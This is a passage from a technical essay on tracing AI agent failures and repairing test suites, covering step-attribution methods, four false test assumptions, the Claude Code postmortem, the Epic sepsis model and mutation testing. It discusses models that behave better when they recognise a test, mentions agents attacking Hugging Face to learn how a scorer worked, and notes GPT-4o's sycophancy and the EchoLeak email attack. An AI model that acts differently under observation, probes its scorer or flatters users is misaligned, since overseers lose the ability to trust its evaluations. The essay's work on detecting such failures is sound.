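Zheng and colleagues then strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy on short traces to 30.16%. Investigators can use this technique only on a model whose internals they can change.

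### Graphs, error propagation and trained attributors

Several methods add structure to the reading of a trace. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a language model to collect small deviations and build a dependency graph of the run. An edge joins two steps only if the model judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to cause it. The model picks a suspect from the graph, then estimates how hypothetical corrections to nearby steps would each change the outcome. On Who&When, this improved step accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. The method needs the correct answer to the task, which investigators of a production failure may first have to work out.

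Liao and colleagues trace the final symptom back through the steps that supplied its information, then work forward again, marking where each error entered, spread or was corrected. They search separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Each search yields up to two candidate steps, and they use a language model to judge which correction would have prevented the failure. When they removed the tracing, accuracy on the long logs fell from 32.76% to 1.72%.

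Developers can also train a model specifically to find failing steps. AgenTracer learns from failures that its developers labelled by replay and from errors they inserted deliberately. *Repairs for Whom?* reports that the label for each replayed failure is the earliest step at which a correction was enough for success, and that a model that could see the right answer proposed the corrections. These labels take a lot of work to produce, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that trains on failed runs without step labels.

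Oh and colleagues score each action without training an attributor. They compare the probability that a model gives the action after reinforcement learning with the probability it gave before, so an action that training made less likely gets a low score. They report that this is nearly as accurate on Who&When as a specially trained method, but it requires both versions of the model.

| Method | Step accuracy, short logs | Step accuracy, long logs |
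|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once, in Liao and colleagues' comparison | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF, an earlier graph method | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Best direct prompt in Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.3% |

All rows but the last come from Liao and colleagues' comparison, which takes several figures from the methods' own papers. Their method beats CHIEF by about two of the 58 long logs and five or six of the 126 short ones. The last row uses different test traces, so it is only loosely comparable, but a plain prompt to a 2026 model appears to do at least as well as an elaborate method built on GPT-4o. A newer model doesn't necessarily improve the elaborate method. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy fell to 40.48% on short logs and 24.56% on long ones.

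At these accuracies, a model's reading is a reasonable way to shortlist steps for replay but too unreliable to settle the cause.

### Testing a diagnosis by intervention

DoVer, a method by Ma and colleagues, tests a language model's diagnosis of a failed run. It divides the run into separate attempts at the task. For each attempt, a language model identifies a suspect step and writes a correction, which can be a new plan or a clearer instruction to another agent. DoVer then restores the run at that step, applies the correction, and continues the run three times.

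After these corrections, 17.6% of replays succeeded on the tasks taken from Who&When, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on maths problems. DoVer counts a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the correction in at least two replays and still made little progress. On the easier set, it validated 34.9% of hypotheses and refuted 23.8%. On the harder tasks, around 60% were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. For example, one agent had no tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page. After the researchers added that tool and improved how the agent read PDFs, DoVer could repair three of the inconclusive cases.

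These success rates include any runs that would have recovered without a correction. If unchanged replays succeeded 27.7% of the time, as they did from random steps in Canale and Soulis's experiment, a useless correction would pass the two-out-of-three rule about 19% of the time. That is higher than the 15–16% of hypotheses that DoVer validated on the harder tasks, but the agents and tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the validations were luck.

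Several methods have since tested diagnoses in similar ways. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe REFLECT, which inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation. It also includes replays with a placebo message or a repair at the wrong step. CausalFlow replaces a step, then runs what follows when possible and otherwise predicts the result.

Canale and Soulis do the most to control for luck, subtracting the success rate of unchanged replays that start at the same step. They asked 13 models to diagnose the 62 failures. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), but no difference between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Individual diagnoses were also unstable. When asked twice, GPT-6 Luna chose the same step only 74% of the time.

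The benchmark rewards any correction that works, early or late. In the kettle case, correcting step 12 would score nearly as well as correcting step 7. Investigators who want the earliest cause still have to test the plausible steps that come before the one a model proposes.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Who&When's logs record agents' messages but mostly omit external state. They did not contain enough to replay a run, so Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures. Such a log would show the agent opening the old return policy but not the failed index update. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that suggests how much external state can matter. Coding agents working on a series of bugs fixed 58.9% when each started from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they started from the code as earlier work had left it.

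The benchmarks also lack production traces. The Who&When tasks come from public question sets with known answers, and Canale and Soulis used a simulated company with an automatic checker. In production, someone first has to decide what a successful run would have looked like. Canale and Soulis also excluded failures that agents often recovered from when restarted, but such failures may be common in production.

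Failures with several causes fit these benchmarks poorly. Who&When allows one label per run, so a model gets no credit for naming another step whose correction would also work. Canale and Soulis give credit for such a step, but they allow only one correction. For 5 of the 62 failures, none of the 13 models could make a repair, and some of those failures may need two corrections.

The labels in Who&When are expert judgements that nobody confirmed by replay. Its successor, Who&When Pro, obtained 12,326 labels through replay by inserting one error into each successful run and letting the same system continue. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but the errors are artificial and each run has only one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp write that none of the replay methods they reviewed, including this one, reports how closely its restored runs matched the originals.

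## Which assumption of the tests was false

Finding the earliest causal failure explains why the system misbehaved, but not why the tests missed it. In the kettle case, the shop's agent refused a valid return because it opened the old 30-day policy, which still ranked first after the search index failed to update. Several weaknesses in the tests could have kept them from catching this. The developers may have rebuilt the index before every test run, so the agent never searched a stale one. They may have tested only purchases under 30 days old or over 60, for which both policies give the same answer. Or the grader may have checked that the agent was polite and quoted a policy, but not whether the refusal was right. These weaknesses need different repairs, and the trace of the failed run doesn't show which ones the suite had.

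### Two averages

A suite's result is an average. Let ℓ(*x*, *a*, *e*) be the loss when the system handles input *x*, faces adversary *a* and runs in environment *e*. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Then

test result = average of ℓ(*x*, *a*, *e*), with *x* from *P*, *a* from *A* and *e* from *E*

production result = average of ℓ′(*x*, *a*, *e*), with *x* from *P*′, *a* from *A*′ and *e* from *E*′

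*P*, *A* and *E* are the inputs, adversaries and environment that the developers assumed, and the versions with a prime are the real ones. ℓ is what the graders scored, and ℓ′ is what matters in use. A developer who relies on the test result makes four assumptions:

| Assumption | What the developer takes for granted | Diagnostic question |
|---|---|---|
| Population | *P* resembles *P*′ | Was the failing group absent, rare or averaged away? |
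| Threat | The adversaries in *A* are as capable as those in *A*′ | Did the test attacker adapt to the defence? |
| Environment | *E* resembles *E*′ | Did serving software, prompts, tools, session length or idle time differ? |
| Measurement | ℓ scores the same property as ℓ′ | Would a person reading the test outputs have seen the fault? |

If all four assumptions hold, the two results differ only by chance. Investigators should rule chance out first, because a suite of 1,000 trials will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests.

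A quick way to narrow down the rest is to run the failing production request through the old suite many times, with the suite's original environment and grader. If the system fails and the grader marks it as a failure, the suite only lacked that input, which is a population fault, or a threat fault if an attacker wrote the request. If the system fails and the grader passes it, the measurement was wrong. If the system succeeds, the environment is the most likely explanation.

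This finds one false assumption, but there may be more. With a freshly rebuilt index, the agent would approve the kettle return, which suggests that the false assumption was about the test environment. But even with a stale index, the suite would have missed the failure if it included no 45-day-old purchases.

### Population

To check the population assumption, investigators count the suite's inputs that belong to the group on which the system failed in production. Suppose the system fails on 30% of such inputs, and the suite has 1,000 inputs in total.

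Suppose a system fails on 30% of inputs from a certain group, and the test set has 1,000 inputs. If none of them belong to the group, the test doesn't measure how the system performs on it. If five do, there is a 17% chance that all five pass (0.7⁵), and one or two failures in 1,000 will look like noise. If 50 do, about 15 will fail, which is ample evidence of a problem. But those failures lower the overall score by only 1.5 percentage points, so a developer who checks only that the total is above 95% will probably release the system.

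When the overall average hides a group's poor results like this, *P* may match *P*′ exactly. This is the easiest fault to confirm, because investigators only have to split the old results by group. They should use the group identified from the production failure, since a search through hundreds of possible groups will turn up a few bad scores by chance.

### Threat

Suppose a developer tests a safeguard on a fixed list of known attacks, and it blocks 99% of them. A real attacker can try again and needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 attempts it is 95%. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

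Attackers, unlike other users, choose what to send after seeing the defence. The average loss over a fixed *A*′ is therefore too optimistic, and a better estimate is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a given amount of knowledge, access and time. *A*′ also changes whenever the developer repairs the defence, so a safeguard that now stops an earlier attack may still fail against later ones.

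Investigators should compare what the test attacker and the real attacker each knew about the defence, how many attempts each had, and which channels each could use to reach the system (the user's own messages, web pages, incoming email). EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, looks like a threat fault, though the public advisories don't cover what Microsoft had tested. Someone with access to the old test attacks could check whether any came by email and whether their writers knew how Copilot filtered its inputs.

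### Environment: the Claude Code postmortem

Investigators can check the environment by listing every way production differed from the tests, then rerunning the same inputs with each difference restored. It is easy to leave a difference off the list, as Anthropic found with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's postmortem of April 23, 2026 describes three changes that had made Claude Code worse that spring and got past the tests for different reasons.

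The clearest environment fault was the bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation history so the model can later see why it made each edit. It also caches the conversation, which makes each new request cheaper. The cached copy was gone after an hour of inactivity, so engineers tried to reduce the cost of resuming by clearing the old reasoning once. The bug instead cleared it on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. If a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning was deleted. These requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reported using up their limits too fast.

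The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

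The tests probably also differed from production in how long sessions lasted. Anthropic doesn't say whether any test left a session idle for an hour and then resumed it, but it calls such sessions a corner case, and an automated test has no reason to pause that long. The bug could still be found by reviewing the code. When Anthropic later had models review the change, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not.

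The prompt instruction to keep answers short is harder to classify. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. Anthropic released it after several weeks of internal testing showed no decline on the evaluations it had chosen. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The narrower set seems to have lacked the tasks on which brevity lowers performance, which would make this a population fault. But Anthropic doesn't describe those tasks or give a margin of error. If the broader set was large, one evaluation could have dropped by chance, though a drop on both models makes that less likely.

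The lower default reasoning effort may not be a failure that offline tests missed. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and users then complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Unless the real drop in intelligence was much larger than the measured one, the tests were accurate and Anthropic misjudged what its users would prefer, which fits its own description of the change as "the wrong tradeoff".

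### Measurement

In a measurement fault, the tests included the right situation but the graders scored the wrong property. To check for one, investigators ask people who know the job what is wrong with a sample of old test outputs that passed. New inputs alone do not fix this kind of fault. They would not have helped the coffee-ordering agent's quality gate, which passed conversations in which people found defects, or OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, which did not score sycophancy.

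Readers who already know about a failure may see it in outputs that don't have it. Mixing in outputs from a version without the fault, without saying which is which, helps prevent this. Some faults can't be seen in a single output. A model that is slightly too agreeable in every answer may look fine until someone compares its answers with another model's. A message confirming a refund looks the same whether or not the refund went through.

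### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

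*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

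This looks like a population fault. Michigan was not one of the three health systems that supplied Epic's data. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later study, which found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once.

But the scoring mattered at least as much. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations in three ways:

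| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The patients, the hospital and the model are the same in every row, so population can't explain the fall. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, doctors had begun tests or treatment before the patient formally met the criteria, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A high score could therefore just mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The model also has little data early in a stay, which may explain part of the fall.

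The definition of sepsis also differed. A researcher on the 2021 study said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. None of these studies applied the stricter scoring at Epic's original three health systems, so they don't show how much of the gap came from differences in patients and how much from differences in measurement.

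Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and let each hospital tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures were roughly accurate.

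The new results still depend on the population. The score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that used another's alert threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. On Epic's advice, the study also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour and had no blood count by then. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model was live during the study, so its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis, which would make the model look more accurate.

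Results also depend on how performance is measured. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Its AUC was 0.86 when each hospitalisation counted once, by its highest score, and 0.62 when every prediction counted. The AUC fell to 0.53 in a simulation of the common practice of muting alerts for eight hours after each one, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones. Doctors see alerts one at a time, so the lower figures are closer to what they would experience. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got 0.75 to 0.85, but with tuned models and a 12-hour window instead of an eight-hour one.

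### Apportioning the gap

When more than one assumption is false, investigators can estimate how much each contributed to the failure by replacing the test version of one factor at a time with the production version and measuring again. The estimates can depend on the order in which they replace the factors.

Suppose that 5% of the return requests in the shop's suite concern purchases 31 to 60 days old, but 25% of those in production do. With a stale index, the agent gets 90% of these requests wrong. It gets 2% of all other requests wrong, and 2% of these too when the index is up to date. The overall failure rates are then:

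| | Up-to-date index (tests) | Stale index (production) |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | 2% | 6.4% |
| Production inputs | 2% | 24% |

The gap is 22 percentage points. If investigators swap the inputs first, nothing changes, and the index then accounts for all 22. If they swap the index first, it accounts for 4.4 points and the inputs for the other 17.6. Both calculations are correct. The failure occurs only when the index is stale and the purchase is a certain age, so whichever factor they swap last appears to account for most of the gap.

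The usual remedy is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. Here the index gets (22 + 4.4) / 2 = 13.2 points and the inputs get (0 + 17.6) / 2 = 8.8. These add up to the whole gap and don't depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

I would still publish the four failure rates, because the averages hide what matters for repairing the suite. The table shows that adding realistic inputs alone would have revealed nothing to the developers, which can't be seen from the 8.8-point average. Testing with a stale index alone would have produced a 6.4% failure rate, enough to raise an alarm, but the developers needed both changes to forecast the 24% rate.

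The table also suggests starting from production conditions and restoring the test conditions one at a time. Restoring the up-to-date index cuts failures from 24% to 2%, and restoring the test inputs cuts them to 6.4%, so both factors are easy to see. Swapping one production condition at a time into the tests has no effect in one case and a small effect in the other. Many production failures probably need several conditions at once, and single swaps into the tests can easily miss all of those conditions.

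The four kinds of assumption can be ordered in 24 ways, but there are only 16 combinations to measure. Investigators need to run only eight of these, because they can score the same saved outputs with both the old grader and a better one. With 1,000 runs per combination, the margin of error around a rate of 6.4% is about 1.5 percentage points.

### Methods for attributing the change

Researchers have developed statistical versions of this procedure for cases where nobody can rerun the system under each combination. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. They write the joint distribution of the variables as a product of mechanisms,

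*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = *P*(*X*₁ | its causes) × … × *P*(*X*ₙ | its causes)

and then replace the old mechanisms with the new ones in succession, recording how far each replacement moves the variable of interest. They point out that the result depends on the order, and they use Shapley values to average over all orders. A contribution can be negative if one change partly offset another. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, a paper from 2026, takes the same procedure as its starting point.

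*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) instead attributes the change in a model's performance to changes in particular causal mechanisms. This is closer to what an investigator wants, since some shifts in the data do no harm and some even help. The method reweights old data to estimate how the model would perform if only certain mechanisms had changed. The paper also shows that performance figures alone can't identify the mechanism responsible. For a model that predicts *Y* as *φX*, the average squared error changes by (1 − *φ*)²(*μ*₂² − *μ*₁²) if *Y* causes *X* and the mean of *Y* moves from *μ*₁ to *μ*₂. It changes by the same amount if *X* causes *Y* and the mean of *X* moves from *μ*₁ to *μ*₂. The analyst therefore has to know the causal graph beforehand.

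The method of Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, doesn't need a causal graph. It trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and treats the inputs that the classifier can't confidently place as shared between the two. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

1. the loss on shared inputs minus the loss on all old inputs, both under the old conditions
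2. the loss on shared inputs under the new conditions minus the loss on them under the old ones
3. the loss on all new inputs minus the loss on shared inputs, both under the new conditions

The first term is large when familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, the second when similar inputs now have different outcomes, and the third when the model does badly on inputs it rarely or never met before. Cai and colleagues tried this on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job:

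| Shift | What the method pointed to | Repair | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in West Virginia, used in Maryland, without data on education | Similar people, different outcomes | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Trained only on people up to 25, used on everyone | Unfamiliar people | Collect data from all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Trained on too many people up to 25, used on everyone | More of the familiar but difficult people | Reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

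These results are encouraging, but the researchers created the shifts themselves and knew what the method should find. They also say that the division between the first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

For an AI system, a large second term would suggest that investigators should look at the environment or the scoring, because the choice of inputs isn't the main cause of the failure. The first and third terms correspond roughly to the population assumption. If the failing group was absent from the suite, reweighting old results can't show how the system treats it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the old data cover everything in the new data.

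*Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) has the design that is easiest to copy. A prediction model had performed differently on historical data from 2019–20 and in live use in 2020–21, but both the period and the software that supplied the data had changed. The researchers therefore extracted the 2020–21 data again with the historical software. Comparing this third dataset with the live data isolates the effect of the software, and comparing it with the 2019–20 data isolates the effect of time. The design includes no 2019–20 data from the live software, so it can't detect an interaction between software and time.

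Following one order requires far fewer estimates, though. With *K* mechanisms, one path through the causal graph requires estimates for *K* combinations, while Shapley values require 2ᴷ⁺¹, according to *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024). For ten mechanisms, that is 10 combinations compared with 2,048.

None of these methods deals well with attackers. Budhathoki and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial changes because they assume that mechanisms change independently, whereas an attacker's choices depend on the defence. Developers of AI agents also seldom have a trustworthy causal graph, but they control the test environment and can usually run the combinations directly instead of estimating their results.

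### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. The shop's developers might have used customers called "Test User" and a database with only ten orders. If the agent is more careful when these signs are present, it will do better in the test suite than in production, even if the requests, policies and graders are all realistic.

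Formally, this is a false assumption about the environment, or about the population if the signs are in the requests. The model can respond only to what reaches it, so some detectable difference between *P* and *P*′ or *E* and *E*′ must explain the failure. This case is hard because the difference may have nothing to do with the task. For example, a developer who checks that the tools and policies match production has no obvious reason to worry about a customer's name.

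A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens the other diagnostics. People who read the test outputs will see good behaviour, because the model did behave well during the test. If a failing production request succeeds in the old suite, the cause may be an ordinary difference in the environment or the model's recognition of the test. The model's written reasoning can help if it mentions a test, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one.

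Investigators can check whether the agent recognized the tests by changing only details that should not affect the answer. If the agent makes more mistakes when "Test User" is replaced with a realistic name, a stale index can't be the reason. They also need a control, such as replacing one realistic name with another, because models can be sensitive to names for reasons unrelated to tests.

Removing one sign at a time may reveal nothing. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of requests if it meets either the odd name or the tiny database, and on 15% if it meets neither. Fixing only one of them leaves the rate at 1%, so an investigator might conclude that neither matters. Starting from production works better here too, because adding either sign to a realistic replay lowers the failure rate from 15% to 1%, provided the model hasn't recognised the replay as a test for some other reason.

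That condition is difficult to check because every replay is itself a test. Investigators can replay the logged requests, restoring the production conditions as closely as possible, and compare the failure rate with the one in the production logs. If the rate is 15% in production and 1% in the replays, either they have failed to restore something that matters or the model is still responding to signs of a test, and they may not be able to tell which.

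Models don't always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. The outside reviewers concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked. If so, the test produced a failure that might not have occurred in ordinary use.

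## Repairing the test suite

Once investigators know which assumption was false, developers can add the failed request to the suite as a new test. In the kettle case, the test would ask the agent to accept the return of a kettle bought 45 days earlier, with the old 30-day policy still ranking first in the search index. A developer could make the agent pass by telling it to accept all kettles, so a pass would be weak evidence that it handles toasters correctly and no evidence that it handles other out-of-date documents correctly.

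### Four kinds of added test

| Added test | In the kettle case | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| The exact incident | The 45-day-old kettle and the stale index | Whether this failure has come back |
| Variants of it | Other products, wordings and purchase dates, with the same stale index | Whether the fix deals with the cause or only with the recorded request |
| Situations that the false assumption excluded | Stale price lists, half-finished index updates, two policies that contradict each other | Whether the same blind spot hides other faults |
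| A representative sample | Requests drawn at random from production, under production conditions | How often the system fails overall, and whether the fix broke something else |

The excluded situations are probably the easiest to forget, because nothing in the trace points to them. The shop's developers had assumed that the agent always searches up-to-date documents. That assumption could also be wrong for price lists, even if no customer has complained about a stale one.

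Developers can estimate how often customers get a wrong answer only from the representative sample. They chose the variants themselves, so if the agent fails 12% of the variants, that doesn't mean 12% of customers get a wrong answer.

Variants should also include requests that the agent ought to refuse, such as one about a kettle bought 75 days ago. Otherwise an agent that accepts everything would pass. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it built tests for web search in Claude. It included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple, because testing only the first kind can produce an agent that searches for almost everything.

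Developers can partly automate turning traces into tests. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes a plain description of a bad behaviour and looks for it in recorded sessions. Short programs find candidates, and a language model confirms them. The system then cuts each recording just before the agent went wrong. The model under test writes the next turn, and a panel of three models grades it. From 252,557 sessions with coding and general-purpose agents, the system made 107 benchmarks with 4,125 cases. Two annotators both confirmed the behaviour in 84 of 100 sampled cases, so developers should read the generated cases before relying on them.

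The nine models that Min and colleagues tested passed only 26.7% of cases on average. Every case comes from a moment when an agent had already gone wrong, so this figure doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave. The grading was also strict. Of the failed responses, 57% avoided the behaviour in question but fell short in some other way. The test stops after one turn, so it can't show whether the agent would have recovered.

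### When the environment or the grader needs the repair

Adding test cases doesn't help if the failure can't occur in the test environment. With a freshly built index, the shop's agent fails about 2% of requests regardless of purchase date, so testing a thousand more requests about 45-day-old purchases wouldn't expose the problem. The developers have to stop rebuilding the index before each test, or test against a copy of the production index.

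The routing bug of August 2025 was a fault of this kind, because it depended on how Anthropic's production servers distributed requests. In response, Anthropic promised to run its quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Another of that month's bugs called for a change in grading. A misconfiguration occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a check can run on the outputs of existing tests, so it needs no new prompts. Anthropic also wrote that its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A grader that checks only the final answer would miss mistakes the model later corrected. Anthropic generally advises developers to grade what an agent produced instead of the path it took, which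 makes sense for judging ability, but counting the mistakes along the way is a better way to detect a faulty server.

Graders can also be too strict. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a research benchmark. A researcher then found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed them and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. Changing the model in response to the 42% would not have fixed these problems.

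### The acceptance test for a repaired suite

Developers should test the repaired suite before they rely on it. The faulty version must fail the suite, the last good version must pass it, and the suite must catch deliberately introduced faults of the same kind. All three conditions are needed because a suite that fails every version would meet the first, and one that contains only the kettle request might meet the first two.

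The last good version is sometimes hard to identify. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was itself somewhat sycophantic, so it might also have failed a good sycophancy test. In the kettle case the software never changed, so the good version is the same agent with an up-to-date index.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) demonstrates the first two conditions on a small scale. The software records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. A developer can then replay some of these from the recording and run the others live with new code. In one of the paper's six incidents, an agent that was asked to trade about $1,000 of stock sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's original request and runs the repaired trading tool live to check whether it blocks the order. In all six incidents, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed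 on both the fix and a harmless edit.

Chawla and Koul also tried replaying everything from the recording, including the tool's result. Those tests still failed after the fix because the repaired tool never ran. The six incidents are simple and use simulated model calls, and the researchers wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together. The results show that the mechanism works, but not how many real faults it would catch.

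### Mutation testing

The third condition comes from ordinary software engineering, where programmers use mutation testing to judge a test suite. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains that they make small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. Each changed version is called a mutant, and a test "kills" it if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

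Chawla and Koul used this method to show how little one recorded incident covers. They made 192 mutants of the repaired tools, and the incident tests killed 51. Of the 141 survivors, 110 made the same decision as the repaired tool on the one input in each recording, so no test built from those recordings could have killed them. The other 31 changed details that the tests were designed not to check. None of the survivors let the original unsafe action through, so the tests did protect against an exact repeat.

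Agents can have faults that are unlike a changed plus sign in code. For *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 mutants of ten multi-agent systems. Some mutants removed a handover between agents, some broke a tool, and some gave an agent a forbidden tool. In an airline's customer-service system, for example, the agent that answers common questions might be given a tool for changing seat bookings. It would still answer questions correctly, so most tests would pass.

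Kahani and Bagherzadeh compared three suites meant to resemble common practice. The best caught 72% of the mutants that changed how the agents used tools or passed on work. For the 177 mutants that could produce a forbidden tool call, the three suites caught between 40% and 56%. A suite that tested every permission and prohibition caught them all, but this was guaranteed because the researchers counted only faults that such tests could reveal. The three ordinary suites were also simple stand-ins, and the agents ran on a small, older model. Still, the reason for the gap would apply elsewhere. Ordinary tests give an agent permitted tasks, and a missing prohibition shows up only when something prompts the agent to do what should have been forbidden.

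For the shop, the mutants should be other ways of making documents out of date, such as skipping the nightly update for one category of product, restoring last year's delivery charges, or indexing two policies with the same date. Whoever creates the mutants should not have seen the new tests, or the mutants may match the tests too neatly. Rule-based mutants often lack the diversity of real faults, according to *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, so a high score may not extend to kinds of fault missing from the list. The score is also imprecise when there are few mutants. If the suite catches 18 of 20, the 95% interval for its true score runs from about 68% to 99%.

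### How many runs the acceptance test needs

An AI system's outputs vary, so "fails the faulty version" has to mean that the faulty version fails measurably more often than the good one. Suppose the faulty version fails 12% of variants and the good one 2%. The number of runs needed for each version is

*n* = [*z*ₐ√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*ᵦ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *p̄* is their average. Setting *z*ₐ to 1.645 gives a one-sided 5% level, which means a 5% chance of flagging a version that is no worse than the good one. Setting *z*ᵦ to 1.282 gives 90% power, a 90% chance of flagging the faulty version. Then

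*n* = (0.594 + 0.453)² / 0.10² ≈ 110

The formula gives slightly too few runs here, because the good version would fail only about two of its 110. A common correction raises the 110 to about 130.

The number grows quickly as the gap narrows:

| Faulty version fails | Good version fails | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 110 |
| 8% | 2% | 225 |
| 5% | 2% | 640 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,245 |
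| 3% | 2% | 4,170 |

Anthropic recommends starting a suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. That is good advice for a new product, but 50 runs of each version give only about a 63% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 12% and 2%.

*AgentAssay* (2026) points out that developers can use stored runs of the old version as the baseline for later comparisons, so only the new version needs fresh runs. The stored runs must have used the same cases and environment, however, so if developers repair the environment, they need to run the old version again too.

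The 110 runs must also use 110 different variants. Suppose the faulty version always fails on 12% of prompts and never on the rest. If the developers run 11 prompts ten times each, there is a 25% chance that none of the 11 is a failing prompt (0.88¹¹), and all 110 runs will pass. With 110 different prompts, the chance is less than one in a million. Repeated runs are more useful when the outcome varies from run to run, but they still count for less than new prompts. If *m* is the number of runs per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, then

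effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, 110 runs provide as much information as 20 independent runs. Variants that differ only in wording have the same problem, so a hundred paraphrases of the kettle request may be little better than one request run a hundred times.

### What grader error does to the comparison

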